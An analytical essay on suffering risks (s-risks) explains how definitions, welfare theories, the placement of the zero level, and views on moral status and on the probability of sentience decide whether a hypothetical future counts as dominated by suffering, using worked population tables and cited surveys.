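# How values decide which futures count as dominated by suffering

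## What an s-risk is, and where value judgements enter

An s-risk, or "suffering risk", is a risk of an event that would cause severe suffering on an astronomical scale. The standard examples lie far in the future. A civilisation might settle other planets and bring wild animals, which would suffer from hunger and disease there as they do on Earth. It might run computer programs that can feel pain, in numbers far larger than any population on Earth. A dictatorship might acquire technology that lets it torment its subjects indefinitely. Researchers disagree about how likely these futures are. They also disagree about which ones count as s-risks and which would be bad on the whole, and no forecast could settle those questions.

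This second disagreement is about values, and a few terms from ethics help explain it. Welfare is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. A moral patient is a being whose welfare matters morally for its own sake. Classical utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare, where happiness adds to the total and suffering subtracts from it, no matter whose it is.

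### Origins, and the contrast with existential risk

Brian Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, argued that settling space would probably multiply suffering, even if humans stayed in charge. Life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that harvested more could run many orders of magnitude more computation than biological brains now do, and total suffering would rise unless it was exceedingly rare among those computations. The suffering could come from animals on planets that humans had made habitable, from simulations detailed enough to contain creatures with feelings, and from "suffering subroutines", parts of larger programs that resemble the brain's pain processes closely enough to involve suffering. Tomasik estimated about a 70 percent chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevented.

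Tomasik's 70 percent estimate covers only total suffering and leaves out happiness and every other good. It is not the chance of a bad future, because a future with more suffering than the alternative could also have more of nearly everything else. In a footnote, he grants that colonisation would plausibly increase happiness too, and that some people feel this makes up for the added suffering.

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor credit Tomasik with essentially coining the term "s-risk". Their essay *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works mainly on s-risks, defined the term and contrasted it with existential risk. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life of earthly origin or "permanently and drastically curtail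 its potential". Althaus and Gloor object that this definition groups very different outcomes together. It covers both an empty universe and a galaxy that a runaway machine has filled with tormented minds. The empty universe contains no suffering, and under many value systems the galaxy is much worse.

Whether every s-risk is also an existential risk depends on what "potential" means. *S-risk FAQ* (Tobias Baumann, 2017) gives two answers. In the first, the categories overlap only partly. Uncontrolled AI could be both kinds of risk, an empty universe would be only an existential risk, suffering subroutines that serve a thriving civilisation would be only an s-risk, and a utopia would be neither. In the second, the meaning of "potential" varies with a person's values. Someone who thinks a cosmic future is worth having only if it is free of severe suffering will say that every s-risk destroys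 our potential and is therefore existential.

Max Daniel ran into the same difficulty in *S-risks*, a 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He introduced s-risks as the worst subclass of existential risks, but the published notes qualify this with the example of a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Regarding such a universe as humanity's full potential, he observes, seems to require the view that the happiness outweighs the suffering. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, still presents s-risks as a special class of existential risks, and cites Althaus and Gloor, who had wanted to separate the two. The disagreement over how to classify s-risks is partly a disagreement about what makes a future worth having.

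### Three tests

Writers on the subject have used "s-risk" in at least three ways, and the differences matter enough to give each a label.

When Baumann's FAQ compares s-risks with existential risks, it defines s-risks by the quantity of suffering they would cause, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Daniel uses nearly the same words but also requires the suffering to be severe. Without that requirement, a paradise spread over many galaxies might count as an s-risk because its residents get a toothache now and then. With enough residents, the toothaches could add up to more than all the pain in Earth's history, yet few people would want to call the place an s-risk. Daniel avoids this by following Bostrom in sorting risks by scope, meaning how many individuals a risk affects, and severity, meaning how bad the outcome is for each of them. A fatal car crash is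 severe for its victim but tiny in scope. A lifetime of torture without escape is arguably more severe than the crash. Factory farming, in Daniel's view, is roughly as severe as an s-risk and falls short only in scope. Even a test based on quantity alone requires a judgement about how bad a battery hen's life is, because the past suffering it uses as a benchmark includes factory farming.

The baseline for comparison also varies, which matters a great deal to anyone who cares about animals. In a separate introduction to the topic, Baumann (2017) writes of suffering that exceeds "anything we've done so far", which points to the harm that humans have caused, whereas the FAQ compares the future with all suffering on Earth from any cause. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023), reports that the meat industry killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970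 on, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. Even at the 2020 rate, the total over half a century would be 3.5 trillion animals, a number that a spacefaring civilisation could easily surpass. But insects have lived and died on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, so someone who thinks that every one of them could suffer must count an immense amount of past suffering under the FAQ's baseline. Counting more kinds of beings therefore raises the threshold as well as the future total, and can make a given future harder to classify as an s-risk.

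Althaus and Gloor use a relative standard instead. For them, an event counts as an s-risk if it would cause a "cosmically significant" amount of suffering, which they judge by comparison with how much suffering we should expect the future to contain. This report calls that the significance test. The expected amount is the average over all the ways the future might go, each weighted by its probability. By suffering they mean "action-relevant" suffering, which DiGiovanni explains as suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control. This restriction excludes suffering beyond anyone's control, which might far exceed the suffering we can affect. If it did, and the baseline included all of it, nothing we could prevent would ever look significant.

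The essay originally defined s-risks by their astronomical scale. The Center's researchers later switched to the relative definition, partly because calling a near-utopia with some remaining headaches an "s-risk" seemed to imply that someone ought to prevent that entire future.

A drawback of the switch is that whether an event counts as an s-risk now depends on how much other suffering one expects. Suppose an event would put 10^17 people (a one followed by seventeen zeros) into lifelong agony. Anna gives a one percent chance to a future with 10^22 lives of agony and expects almost no suffering otherwise, so her expected total is 10^20 lives, and the event amounts to a thousandth of it. Ben gives the same chance to a future with only 10^19 such lives, so his expected total is 10^17, and the event equals all of it. Anna and Ben can share every value and still disagree about whether the event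 is an s-risk. Althaus and Gloor name no threshold, so it is unclear whether a thousandth is too little.

The third usage is looser. *S-risks*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that it has "seen various possible definitions" and that people who talk about s-risks often mean outcomes worse than human extinction. Asking whether an outcome is worse than extinction is close to asking whether suffering outweighs everything good in the future, which can be called the balance test. The two questions coincide if extinction leaves nothing behind and an empty future has a value of zero. But Althaus and Gloor point out that futures without humans could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain, and 80,000 Hours mentions an AI that wipes out humanity and then keeps developing technology while animals or digital minds that could suffer still exist. A comparison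 with zero is therefore cleaner than a comparison with extinction.

The estimated probability of an s-risk also depends on which test is used. 80,000 Hours thinks it very likely that the future will contain at least some suffering, potentially vastly more than Earth has seen, because there may be so many more individuals. It guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, much less likely than extinction itself. A probability of "s-risk" is therefore hard to interpret unless the writer specifies which of these is meant.

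### An s-risk inside a good future

Althaus and Gloor describe a hypothetical future that already contains 10^35 happy individuals, and an event that would create 10^25 unhappy ones. They call this an s-risk but say it is not an existential risk.

The case passes the size test, provided that "unhappy" means severely unhappy and that Earth's past does not contain a comparable number of suffering insects. Althaus and Gloor evidently think it also passes their significance test, though that requires an assumption about how much suffering one expected beforehand. It fails the balance test by a wide margin. There are ten billion happy individuals for each unhappy one, so the suffering would outweigh the happiness only for someone who thinks one of these unhappy lives counts for more than ten billion of the happy ones. Althaus and Gloor concede only, in a footnote, that the future would have been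 better still if the 10^25 unhappy individuals had been happy too, and that in this rather weak sense some potential is wasted.

In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2025) argues that "risk" and "disaster" are value-laden terms. To call something a risk is to say that it is unwanted or undesirable, and people with different values disagree about what is undesirable. So he often writes of "purported" risks, especially where he doubts that the thing in question is bad. He thinks mixed outcomes, which contain both horrible lives and fortunate ones, should count as risks, and he adds that s-risks are generally taken to include them as long as the severe suffering is vast.

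That fits the size and significance tests well, since happiness plays no part in either. But agreeing with Knutsson here doesn't settle whether to welcome or dread the mixed future as a whole. An s-risk is a risk of an event, and the two tests concern the suffering that event brings. A suffering-dominated future is a whole future in which the bad outweighs the good, on a stated set of values. In the case of the 10^35, nearly everyone can agree that the event is worth preventing, other things being equal, and many of them would be delighted with the future even if nobody prevented it.

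A future can also be dominated by suffering without being an s-risk. Suppose a disaster reduces humanity to a million people, who live in misery for a century and then die out, with no other sentient life left on the planet. Suffering dominates that future on almost any view, but it adds very little to the suffering that has already occurred on Earth, so on the size test the future is not an s-risk. It is clearest to use "s-risk" for the size and significance tests and "suffering-dominated" for the balance test, and to state the values behind the judgement each time.

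Much of the literature shifts between the two, especially on priorities. Baumann attributes the dispute over whether s-risks or existential risks are more urgent to population ethics, the branch of ethics that compares outcomes containing different lives. The size of a risk alone cannot settle that dispute.

### A worked future

An invented example, which we will call the worked future, makes it easier to see where values enter. It is not a prediction, and its figures are chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple. A civilisation has spread across many star systems. Most of its people flourish, but about one in a thousand spends a whole life in agony. The civilisation has brought small wild animals to its planets, where their lives go somewhat badly. It also relies on digital workers, which are programs whose lives go somewhat badly too if they feel anything.

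| Population | Number | Welfare per life | Number times welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing people | 10^20 | +1 | +10^20 |
| People in lifelong agony | 10^17 | −1 | −10^17 |
| Small wild animals | 10^23 | −0.1, before any moral weight | −10^22 |
| Digital workers | 10^22 | −0.1, if they are sentient | −10^21 |

Zero on this scale marks a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Moral weight is how much a being's welfare counts compared with a human's. The animals' figure has not yet been adjusted for moral weight. The digital workers, if they are sentient, have the same moral weight as people.

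The 10^17 people in agony are enough by themselves to meet the size test if the comparison is with human history. More than a hundred billion humans have been born, and 10^17 is nearly a million times that. It is also almost thirty thousand times the 3.5 trillion farmed animals. If the comparison is with every insect that ever lived, the result depends on how much insects count. As Anna and Ben found, the significance test can't be applied until someone specifies what other futures are possible and how likely they are.

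Three people who agree on every fact about who lives and what happens to them can apply the balance test and get three different answers. The first counts only humans, adds up the top two rows, and gets about +10^20, a very good future with a thousand flourishing lives for each life in agony. The second also counts the digital workers, because she believes they are sentient. Her total is about −9 × 10^20, and the bad outweighs the good by roughly ten to one. The third adds the animals and gives each the same weight as a human. His total is about −1.1 × 10^22, and the bad outweighs the good by a factor of 110.

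All three multiplied and added, as a classical utilitarian would, but even that required judgements that the sums don't show. One is about what suffering is and when it makes a life bad overall. Using −0.1 in the table requires assuming that there is a fact about where zero lies, and that the short life of a small animal falls just below it. The figure also doesn't distinguish a dull, slightly unpleasant life from a mostly pleasant one that ends in terror, a difference that matters to people who care only about severe suffering. Some people may also care whether the suffering is voluntary. DiGiovanni writes mainly about involuntary suffering because he considers its badness less controversial, though he says the definition of an s-risk doesn't require this restriction.

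The table also depends on who counts. If the digital workers have no experiences, their row drops out of the table, and the same is true of the animals. Someone also has to decide how much weight to give those who do count. The animals' row is the largest in the table if they get the same weight as humans, and negligible if they get a millionth of it.

The size and significance tests need nothing further except a way of totalling the suffering. The balance test also requires a view about what can make up for suffering. The table scores agony at −1 and flourishing at +1, as if the two were equal and opposite, and Althaus and Gloor adopt the same convention when they discuss whether the future will contain more happiness than suffering. They say that such ratios seem meaningless without an exchange rate between the two. Counting only the humans, the worked future is negative for anyone who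 thinks a life of agony is more than a thousand times as bad as a flourishing life is good. People who think no amount of happiness can make up for a life of agony will reject that future however many flourishing lives there are for each one in agony.

Multiplying each life's welfare by the number of lives is also open to dispute, because it counts a flourishing person who would otherwise never have existed as a gain of +1. Some philosophers deny that this is a gain, since nobody would have missed out had that person never been born. If they are right, the 10^20 flourishing lives don't count in the future's favour, and nothing offsets the 10^17 lives of agony.

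## What counts as suffering, and when a life is bad overall

In the worked future, every life has a number for its welfare: +1 for a flourishing person, −1 for a person in lifelong agony. Philosophers mostly agree that such a number measures what is good or bad for someone in itself, but they disagree about what that is. Money doesn't count, because it is good for people only because of what they can get with it. The Happier Lives Institute, in *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), sorts their answers into three families, following the philosopher Derek Parfit.

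### Three theories of welfare

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes hedonism as the theory that the best life for someone is the happiest one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry attributes a simple version to Jeremy Bentham, in which pleasures and pains count by their intensity and duration. Parfit doubts that all pleasures share a common feeling, since quenching a thirst and reading a tragedy feel nothing alike. He thinks pleasures are experiences that people want while they are having them, and pains are experiences that they don't want. He calls this view preference-hedonism. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be euphoric and confused. Preference-hedonism surprisingly implies that the torment was the better state of mind for Freud, even though euphoria would have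 been more pleasant.

According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not this produces any feeling. Someone who wants not to be deceived is worse off for being deceived, even if they never find out. Parfit thinks that only desires about one's own life should count. Otherwise, if you once met a sick stranger on a train and wanted them to recover, their recovery would improve your life even if you never heard about it.

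Parfit also prefers to count only "global" desires, which concern a whole life or a large part of it. In his example, someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake each morning with an overwhelming desire for another dose, and you will always have one available. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful. If we add up all your satisfied desires, the injection greatly improves your life, because you satisfy a strong desire every day. Parfit finds this implausible. You would rather not be an addict, and that preference already takes the daily cravings into account.

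Objective-list theories, the third family, hold that certain things are good or bad for people regardless of what they want. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. His examples of bad things include being deceived or manipulated and losing one's liberty or dignity.

### Two populations

Imagine two more futures. In one, a vast population lives in captivity, and a drug keeps everyone content. In the other, an equally vast population is free. Its members govern themselves, make discoveries and raise their children well, but they are miserable more often than they are happy.

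| Theory | The drugged captives | The free but miserable people |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hedonism | Good | Bad |
| Preference-hedonism | Good, if they want the experiences they have | Good, if they share Freud's preference |
| Desire theory (global) | Bad, if they want above all to be free | Good, if they want the lives they have |
| Objective list | Bad, if captivity outweighs contentment | Good, if their achievements outweigh the misery |

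A simple hedonist and an objective-list theorist can agree on every fact about these futures and give opposite verdicts on both. The objective-list verdicts depend on how much weight each item on the list gets. Contentment could be listed as a good and misery as a bad, although Parfit's examples of bads don't include misery. Someone who adopts an objective list therefore still has to decide how much liberty matters compared with contentment.

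If the drug has also removed the captives' wish to be free, their actual desires are satisfied, and desire theories have trouble counting their lives as bad. Parfit argues that we should also consider the desires people would have had in the alternatives open to them. If the captives are mildly glad of their lives, and would have been very glad of free ones, freedom would have been better for them. But this comparison only ranks the two lives, so the captives' lives could still be good.

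On any theory, the captives do not suffer in the ordinary sense of the word, so their future fails the size test and isn't an s-risk. Anyone who thinks it is a catastrophe needs a wider category, such as Lukas Gloor's "downside risks". He defines these as risks of events that would bring about disvalue on a cosmically significant scale, where disvalue can include things other than suffering, such as inequality and the violation of preferences. He notes that some moral views also count violations of rights. Someone who thinks captivity is bad in itself would count the captives' future as a downside risk. Similarly, if inequality is bad in itself, the gap between the flourishing people and those in agony in the worked future counts against that future, and the table of populations leaves this out.

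### "Severe" and "involuntary"

Even people who care only about suffering need to define it. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) uses the word for an overall bad feeling at a given moment, so a runner with sore legs isn't suffering if the run as a whole feels good. Definitions of s-risks usually add that the suffering must be severe. In a joint introduction to the field, Knutsson and Vinding illustrate severe suffering with a person whose entire family has just been murdered, and they point out that much worse things happen. The example doesn't specify how bad suffering must be to count as severe.

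The Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS), a campaigning group, has tried to quantify this. Between September 2024 and March 2025 it ran an online pilot survey in which people rated suffering from 0 to 10, with 10 as the worst imaginable and "literally unbearable". The 485 respondents were each given a list of more than 110 conditions and chose up to three that had caused some of their worst suffering. They estimated how much of a year they had spent at 4 or above, at 7 or above ("severe") and at 9 or above ("extreme"). The survey produced 595 usable condition selections.

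The choice of threshold changed how the conditions compared. People with cluster headaches, which cause excruciating pain around one eye, reported an average of 112 days a year of extreme suffering, and those with depression reported 25. At the threshold for severe suffering, which is two points lower, the figures were about 134 and 77 days. Measured by days per patient, someone who counts only extreme suffering would rank cluster headaches as more than four times as bad as depression, but less than twice as bad if they counted all severe suffering.

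These durations are almost certainly too long. OPIS calculated that untreated patients with three hours of severe attacks a day, either for three months of the year or all year round, would average about 17 days of extreme suffering during attacks. Alfredo Parra estimated roughly one day, based on the pain of individual attacks and allowing for treatment. The survey's durations are longer than Parra's partly because it also covered dread and other distress between attacks. But respondents probably also labelled whole stretches of time by their worst moments. OPIS also recruited partly through patient support groups, so the sample leans towards the worst cases. The survey is better evidence that the threshold matters than of how much suffering lies above any particular threshold.

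In the worked future, the threshold matters even more. If only agony counts as severe suffering, 10^17 people are suffering severely. If a life that goes somewhat badly is enough, the small wild animals and the digital workers count too (assuming they feel anything), and the number rises more than a millionfold, to over 10^23. The result of the size test could therefore change even though the facts stay the same.

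The other qualifier, "involuntary", is less common, though DiGiovanni mostly adopts it. Knutsson and Vinding describe two situations the word could cover. In one, the victim objects, for instance by finding the suffering unbearable or by judging that nothing could make up for it. In the other, the victim hasn't agreed, perhaps because the pain is too great for thought or because the victim belongs to a species that can't form such judgements. All animal suffering counts as involuntary if the word means that the victim hasn't consented, but most of it doesn't count if the word means that the victim objects in words or thoughts.

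The future of the free but miserable people may not count as an s-risk on either reading. If they know that a drug would end their misery but, like Freud, decline it for the sake of their work, their suffering is arguably voluntary. A definition that requires involuntary suffering would then exclude their future, however intense the misery. A simple hedonist would still say that suffering dominates it.

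### The zero level

None of this settles when a life is bad overall, meaning that it falls below the zero level. Some lives are easy to place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who is in the most terrible agony and will remain so, and whose life is worse for that person than no life at all. Lives near the zero level are harder to place, and they make up most of the future in the worked example.

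In *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, Woodard shows that a life can contain something bad without being bad overall. Suppose Laila breaks her arm on Tuesday. The pain is bad for her, but her life may be going well, and even Tuesday may be a good day on the whole. Lacking something good is also different from having something bad. Suppose Ash loves chocolate but loses his sense of taste one day, so eating it gives him no pleasure. His day is worse than it would have been, but nothing bad has been added to it.

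Woodard tells the two apart by introducing the idea of a neutral feature, which in itself makes no difference to how well a life goes. A bad feature makes a life worse than it would be with a neutral feature in its place, and a good feature makes it better. Woodard points out that a life with only neutral features doesn't necessarily have a value of zero, because simply being alive might have some positive or negative value of its own.

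That possibility could overturn the verdict on the worked future. The small animals and digital workers are at −0.1 each, and the person who counted every being equally got a total of about −1.1 × 10^22. If being alive is worth 0.2 to any being that can feel, and the original figures left this out, the animals and workers move to +0.1 and the total becomes about +1.1 × 10^22, even though nobody's experiences have changed. When a population is this large and its members' welfare is this close to zero, a small disagreement about where zero lies affects the total more than everything that happens to the people.

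Surveys don't establish the point below which a life is bad overall. They often ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and Vinding objects in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* that this scale has no negative answers. A person who answers 4 might mean that their life is modestly worth living or not worth living at all. A researcher adding up these answers has to decide separately which rating counts as zero, and that choice can determine whether the total is positive.

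### Episodes and whole lives

Suppose that each of the 10^20 flourishing people in the worked example has a wonderful life of 80 years that includes one hour of torture. The torture doesn't increase the number of people with bad lives, but it totals 10^20 hours, as much as if 1.4 × 10^14 people had been tortured without a break for 80 years. That number of people is more than a thousand times the number of humans who have ever lived.

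The two methods need not conflict for someone who simply adds up all welfare, moment by moment. The hour of torture subtracts a large amount from a much larger positive total, whether or not we add within each life first. The methods conflict when we set a threshold. Someone who counts only severe suffering will find a vast amount of it when assessing episodes and none when assessing whole lives. The hour can also go uncounted on Parfit's global version of the desire theory, if each person looks back and prefers the life as a whole, torture included, to any available alternative.

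The reverse can happen with the small wild animals, whose −0.1 is a whole-life figure. If each of them spends an hour in terror before it dies, the total is about 1.1 × 10^19 years of terror, before any adjustment for moral weight. The 10^17 people in lifelong agony, if they live to 80, endure about 8 × 10^18 years. If we count episodes of suffering, the animals' total is larger, assuming their terror is as intense as the people's agony, even though no animal's life looks worse than "somewhat bad".

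Parfit argues for judging lives as wholes by imagining a choice between fifty superb years and an endless life in which each day is barely worth living. If we add up the good in each day, the endless life eventually has the larger total, but Parfit doesn't believe it would be the better life. Ben Bramble goes further and argues that only whole lives have a level of welfare, a claim that Ben Bradley disputes. But a person's judgement of her own life can change. A woman of 80 may say that her life was worth the hour of torture she endured, though during that hour she might have said that nothing could be worth it. Knutsson and Vinding think that a victim's judgement made during such suffering deserves respect. It isn't obvious that either of her opinions should overrule the other.

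Some evidence suggests that people's ratings of their lives miss their worst experiences. In the OPIS survey, the 42 people who listed cluster headaches as their first condition, and still had them, rated their life satisfaction at 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.8 for all respondents. Across the whole sample, the correlation between life satisfaction and current suffering was −0.52, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. OPIS suggests that the headache patients' ratings stay relatively high because their attacks come and go and because many belong to a supportive patient community. If so, the ratings may be accurate judgements of their lives and still give very little information about the attacks.

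Macchia, Kaats and colleagues (2025), in *Physical pain as a component of subjective wellbeing*, studied a similar question with far larger samples. They used self-reports from 187,160 people in 22 countries in the Global Flourishing Study and more than two million people in 163 countries in the Gallup World Poll. Correlations between physical pain and the usual measures of wellbeing, such as life satisfaction, happiness and worry, ranged only from −0.28 to 0.30, so none of these measures can replace a question about pain.

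Macchia and colleagues also used regressions to check whether pain was just a sign of poor health. After they controlled for age, income and other characteristics, people who felt more anxious, sad or stressed reported more pain, and adding health problems to the model reduced that link by only 11 to 19 percent. In a factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that tend to vary together, pain grouped with worry, sadness and stress among people who reported no health problems. The researchers propose including physical pain among the negative feelings that wellbeing research measures.

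Neither survey asked about the intensity of pain in any detail. Gallup asked people whether they had felt pain during a lot of the previous day, yes or no, so someone with a nagging backache and someone in torment would give the same answer. So although the low correlations show that the standard measures miss a good deal of pain, we can't tell from them how much severe suffering the measures miss.

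In a small study that Vinding describes, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger signalled students on their phones at random times and asked whether they would want to relive the experience they had just had. On average they said no 72 percent of the time. Metzinger suspects that people tell themselves a flattering story about their lives that hides how most moments feel, but he concedes that the data are too weak to establish this. The question is also a poor test of whether an experience is worse than neutral. Few people would want to relive ten minutes of waiting for a bus, but that hardly makes the wait worse than being unconscious.

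### Whether happiness is more than the absence of suffering

Some philosophers deny that any life can be above the zero level, the point that is supposed to separate good lives from bad ones. Knutsson and Vinding find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake. They describe lives as either flawed or flawless, and a flawless life, with no disturbance or frustrated preference, is as good as a life can get. They regard empty space as flawless too. They accept that people feel joy and excitement but deny that these feelings are a positive counterpart to suffering. They add that their concern for suffering doesn't depend on this view, since one can believe in positive value and still think that preventing severe suffering matters more.

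Vinding finds earlier versions of this idea in Epicurus, in some Buddhist traditions and in Schopenhauer, who held that satisfaction is only the release from a pain or a want. Gloor's version, tranquilism, holds that a state of mind is bad if and only if it contains a craving for change. On this view, ecstasy, quiet contentment and not existing are equally good. Gloor applies tranquilism only to the value of experiences, which leaves room for other values, such as achieving one's goals in life.

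If no life can be better than zero, the 10^20 flourishing people no longer count in favour of the future in the worked example, and they may even count against it. Suppose each of their lives is a thousandth of the way from flawless to lifelong agony. Their small troubles would then be as bad in total as the agony of all 10^17 people in the row below. People whose concern is severe suffering might reject this result because it depends on adding up minor troubles.

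Most people will object that they often accept pain for the sake of pleasure, which would make little sense if pleasure had no value. Vinding replies that we feel faintly dissatisfied through much of ordinary life, but are so used to it that we mistake it for a neutral state. On this view, visiting a friend relieves a longing, and exercise relieves restlessness. He cites a review in which the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues report that people have many more techniques for escaping bad moods than for bringing on good ones.

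The psychological finding only weakly supports this, because we would expect it just as much if happiness were a real good and bad moods were merely more urgent. The appeal to unnoticed dissatisfaction is hard to test. If someone reports going from feeling fine to feeling wonderful, a proponent can always say that "fine" concealed a craving, and it isn't clear what report would count against the theory. Vinding has a stronger argument when he asks what is missing from the state of someone who is perfectly content and wants nothing else. To call that state inferior to bliss, we have to overrule the person in it. A defender of happiness can answer that people who want nothing more may still be missing something, as the drugged captives might be, though anyone who thinks welfare consists only in getting what one wants can't give this answer.

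Thomas Hurka objects to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimise suffering. Given a choice between creating nothing and creating a world of billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom has a brief toothache, a negative utilitarian would have to create nothing. Hurka calls this absurd. Knutsson and Vinding reply that intuitions about such cases may be biased, that rival theories have worse implications, and that nobody will ever face this choice. The last reply helps when setting practical priorities, but it doesn't make the verdict any easier to accept. For anyone who holds that nothing has positive value, the billions of ecstatic lives can't offset the toothache, so the empty world is better.

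Vinding also describes a less extreme view, which he attributes to David Pearce and Clark Wolf. On this view, some happy states are better than neutral ones, but relieving suffering always takes priority over adding happiness for those already well off. The flourishing people in the worked example would then have lives above zero, but those lives would still not make up for the agony.

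## Whose suffering counts

The three people who added up the worked future got different totals because they counted different beings, and none of them gave a reason for their choice. To justify it, they would have to explain what makes a being a moral patient, or what gives it "moral status", the term used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*. Philosophers have proposed four main answers: the ability to feel, the ability to reason, membership of a species, and relationships with others.

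### What gives a being moral status

*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) compares a ball flying across a field with the child who chases it. The ball has no point of view, so nothing that happens to it is good or bad for it, whereas the child can enjoy the chase or get hurt. Utilitarians such as Peter Singer conclude that sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is what matters morally, and that a being without it has no interests to protect.

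The hardest case for this view involves a dog and a human whose cognitive impairment is so severe and permanent that the two have similar mental abilities. Most people think the human has much stronger claims on us. Sentience can't explain why, since both can feel and have about as much to lose. Some philosophers, including Tom Regan, accept that the human's claims are no stronger. But the case matters less here because it mainly concerns killing, experiments and rescue. Someone can think the human has a stronger right to life and still include the dog's pain in a total of suffering.

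Immanuel Kant held that dignity comes from autonomy, the capacity to set one's own ends by reasoning. Christine Korsgaard defends a version of this view, arguing that when we choose something because we judge it worthwhile, we presuppose the value of our own rational capacities, so we must recognise the value of the same capacities in others.

The standard objection is that infants can't reason in this way. Appealing to their potential doesn't obviously help. Joel Feinberg points out that a potential president of the United States has no right to command the army, and some people with severe impairments don't have the potential to reason in this way. Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum suggest that a baby who plays "I smile, then you smile" with a parent is already following rules, if incompletely, much as a beginner who picks out notes is already playing the piano. They think this gives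 the baby a higher status than a dog, though perhaps not full moral status.

Kant recognised only one level of moral status, which depended on rationality, so animals had none, and cruelty to a dog was wrong only because it might make people crueller to each other. Many others who value rational agency, such as Jeff McMahan, think all sentient beings have some status. Leaving the animals out of the worked future requires Kant's stronger claim that they have none, which is hard to believe about pain. A person in agony may be unable to reason while it lasts. A Kantian can reply that he still has the capacity to reason, but that seems an odd explanation of why his agony is bad.

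Counting every member of the human species would include the infants and impaired adults whom Kant's criterion leaves out. But if some members of an intelligent Martian species were born with severe impairments, a human and a Martian with the same abilities would have different moral status, which looks arbitrary. We could instead count every member of any species whose typical members can reason. In McMahan's thought experiment, scientists enhance some chimpanzees into "Superchimps". If the Superchimps came to outnumber the ordinary chimps, the norm for the species would change, and the ordinary chimps would gain status although nothing about them had changed. A civilisation spread across many star systems might also split into several species, so strictly requiring people to be human could exclude some of the 10^20 flourishing people.

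Relationships give people special duties. Parents owe their children more than strangers do, and Robert Nozick suggests that we may have similar duties to fellow humans. McMahan objects that on this view a visiting Martian would have no reason not to kill a human baby. A baby's moral status should give everyone a reason not to kill it. Relationships also can't settle whether a whole future is bad, because the answer would depend on who is asking.

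In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) review three books on moral status, including one by the anthropologist Webb Keane about how cultures treat robots as servants, companions or even gods. They note that developers could design AI systems to be especially good at attracting devotion or romantic attachment. If attachment conferred moral status, a company could decide whether its product had that status by making it more or less lovable. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think we still need to ask whether the system feels anything.

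| Criterion | People | Small wild animals | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Count | Count if they can feel | Count if they can feel |
| Rational agency alone | Count | Don't count | Count if they can reason |
| Human species | Count while they remain human | Don't count | Don't count |
| Relationships | Count for those with ties to them | Count for those with ties to them | Count for those with ties to them |

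If rational agency is enough for moral status, digital workers that feel nothing could count morally. Under a desire theory of welfare, their lives could be bad if their owners frustrate their goals. Such lives could then make the future bad overall without adding any suffering to it.

Sentience is the natural criterion for whose suffering counts, because only sentient beings can suffer. The other criteria matter only as grounds for ignoring the suffering of some sentient beings, and none of the arguments above for doing so is convincing.

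### Multiplying by the probability of sentience

Nobody yet knows whether the digital workers would be sentient. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) attributes this difficulty to the problem of other minds, which arises because each of us has direct access only to our own mind. Theories of consciousness don't settle the question, since some attribute consciousness to only a few kinds of beings and others, such as panpsychism, attribute it to everything. Sebo concludes that we shouldn't assign even microbes a zero probability of sentience.

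The simplest way to handle the uncertainty is to multiply a being's welfare by the probability that it is sentient. If the digital workers have a probability *p* of being sentient, their row becomes −*p* × 10^21. Adding the flourishing people's +10^20 gives a negative total once *p* exceeds 0.1. Including the people in agony lowers the threshold only to 0.0999.

A future can have a negative expected total and still probably be good. The workers presumably share a design, so either all of them are sentient or none are. If *p* is 0.2, the expected total is −10^20, yet there is an 80 percent chance that the workers feel nothing and the future is very good, and a 20 percent chance that the bad outweighs the good by ten to one. On the standard theory of rational choice, someone deciding whether to bring this future about should go by the expected total, even though suffering probably wouldn't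 dominate it.

### Pascal's bugging

Multiplying welfare by the probability of sentience gives strange results when a population is large enough. Suppose the civilisation also runs 10^34 tiny control programs, which open valves and adjust the heating. There is a one-in-a-billion chance that they can feel anything, and if they can, each has a welfare of −0.0001. Their expected total is −10^21, ten times the size of the flourishing people's total, so they determine whether the civilisation counts as dominated by suffering, even though they almost certainly feel nothing.

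Sebo calls this sort of result "Pascal's bugging", after Eliezer Yudkowsky's puzzle of Pascal's mugging. A mugger asks you for $10 and promises to return with $20 tomorrow. You refuse because you doubt he will keep his word, so he keeps raising the offer. If the promised sum grows fast enough compared with your doubts, the standard theory of rational choice eventually requires you to pay.

Utilitarians already face a similar problem when a tiny chance of creating a vast, happy population seems to outweigh a much better chance of helping people alive today. Sebo observes that the mathematics is the same for microbes, which certainly exist but are very unlikely to be sentient. His main real-world candidate is the nematode, a microscopic worm with about 300 neurons. By one informal estimate, Earth contains between 10^23 and 10^24 neurons, and nematodes may have most of them.

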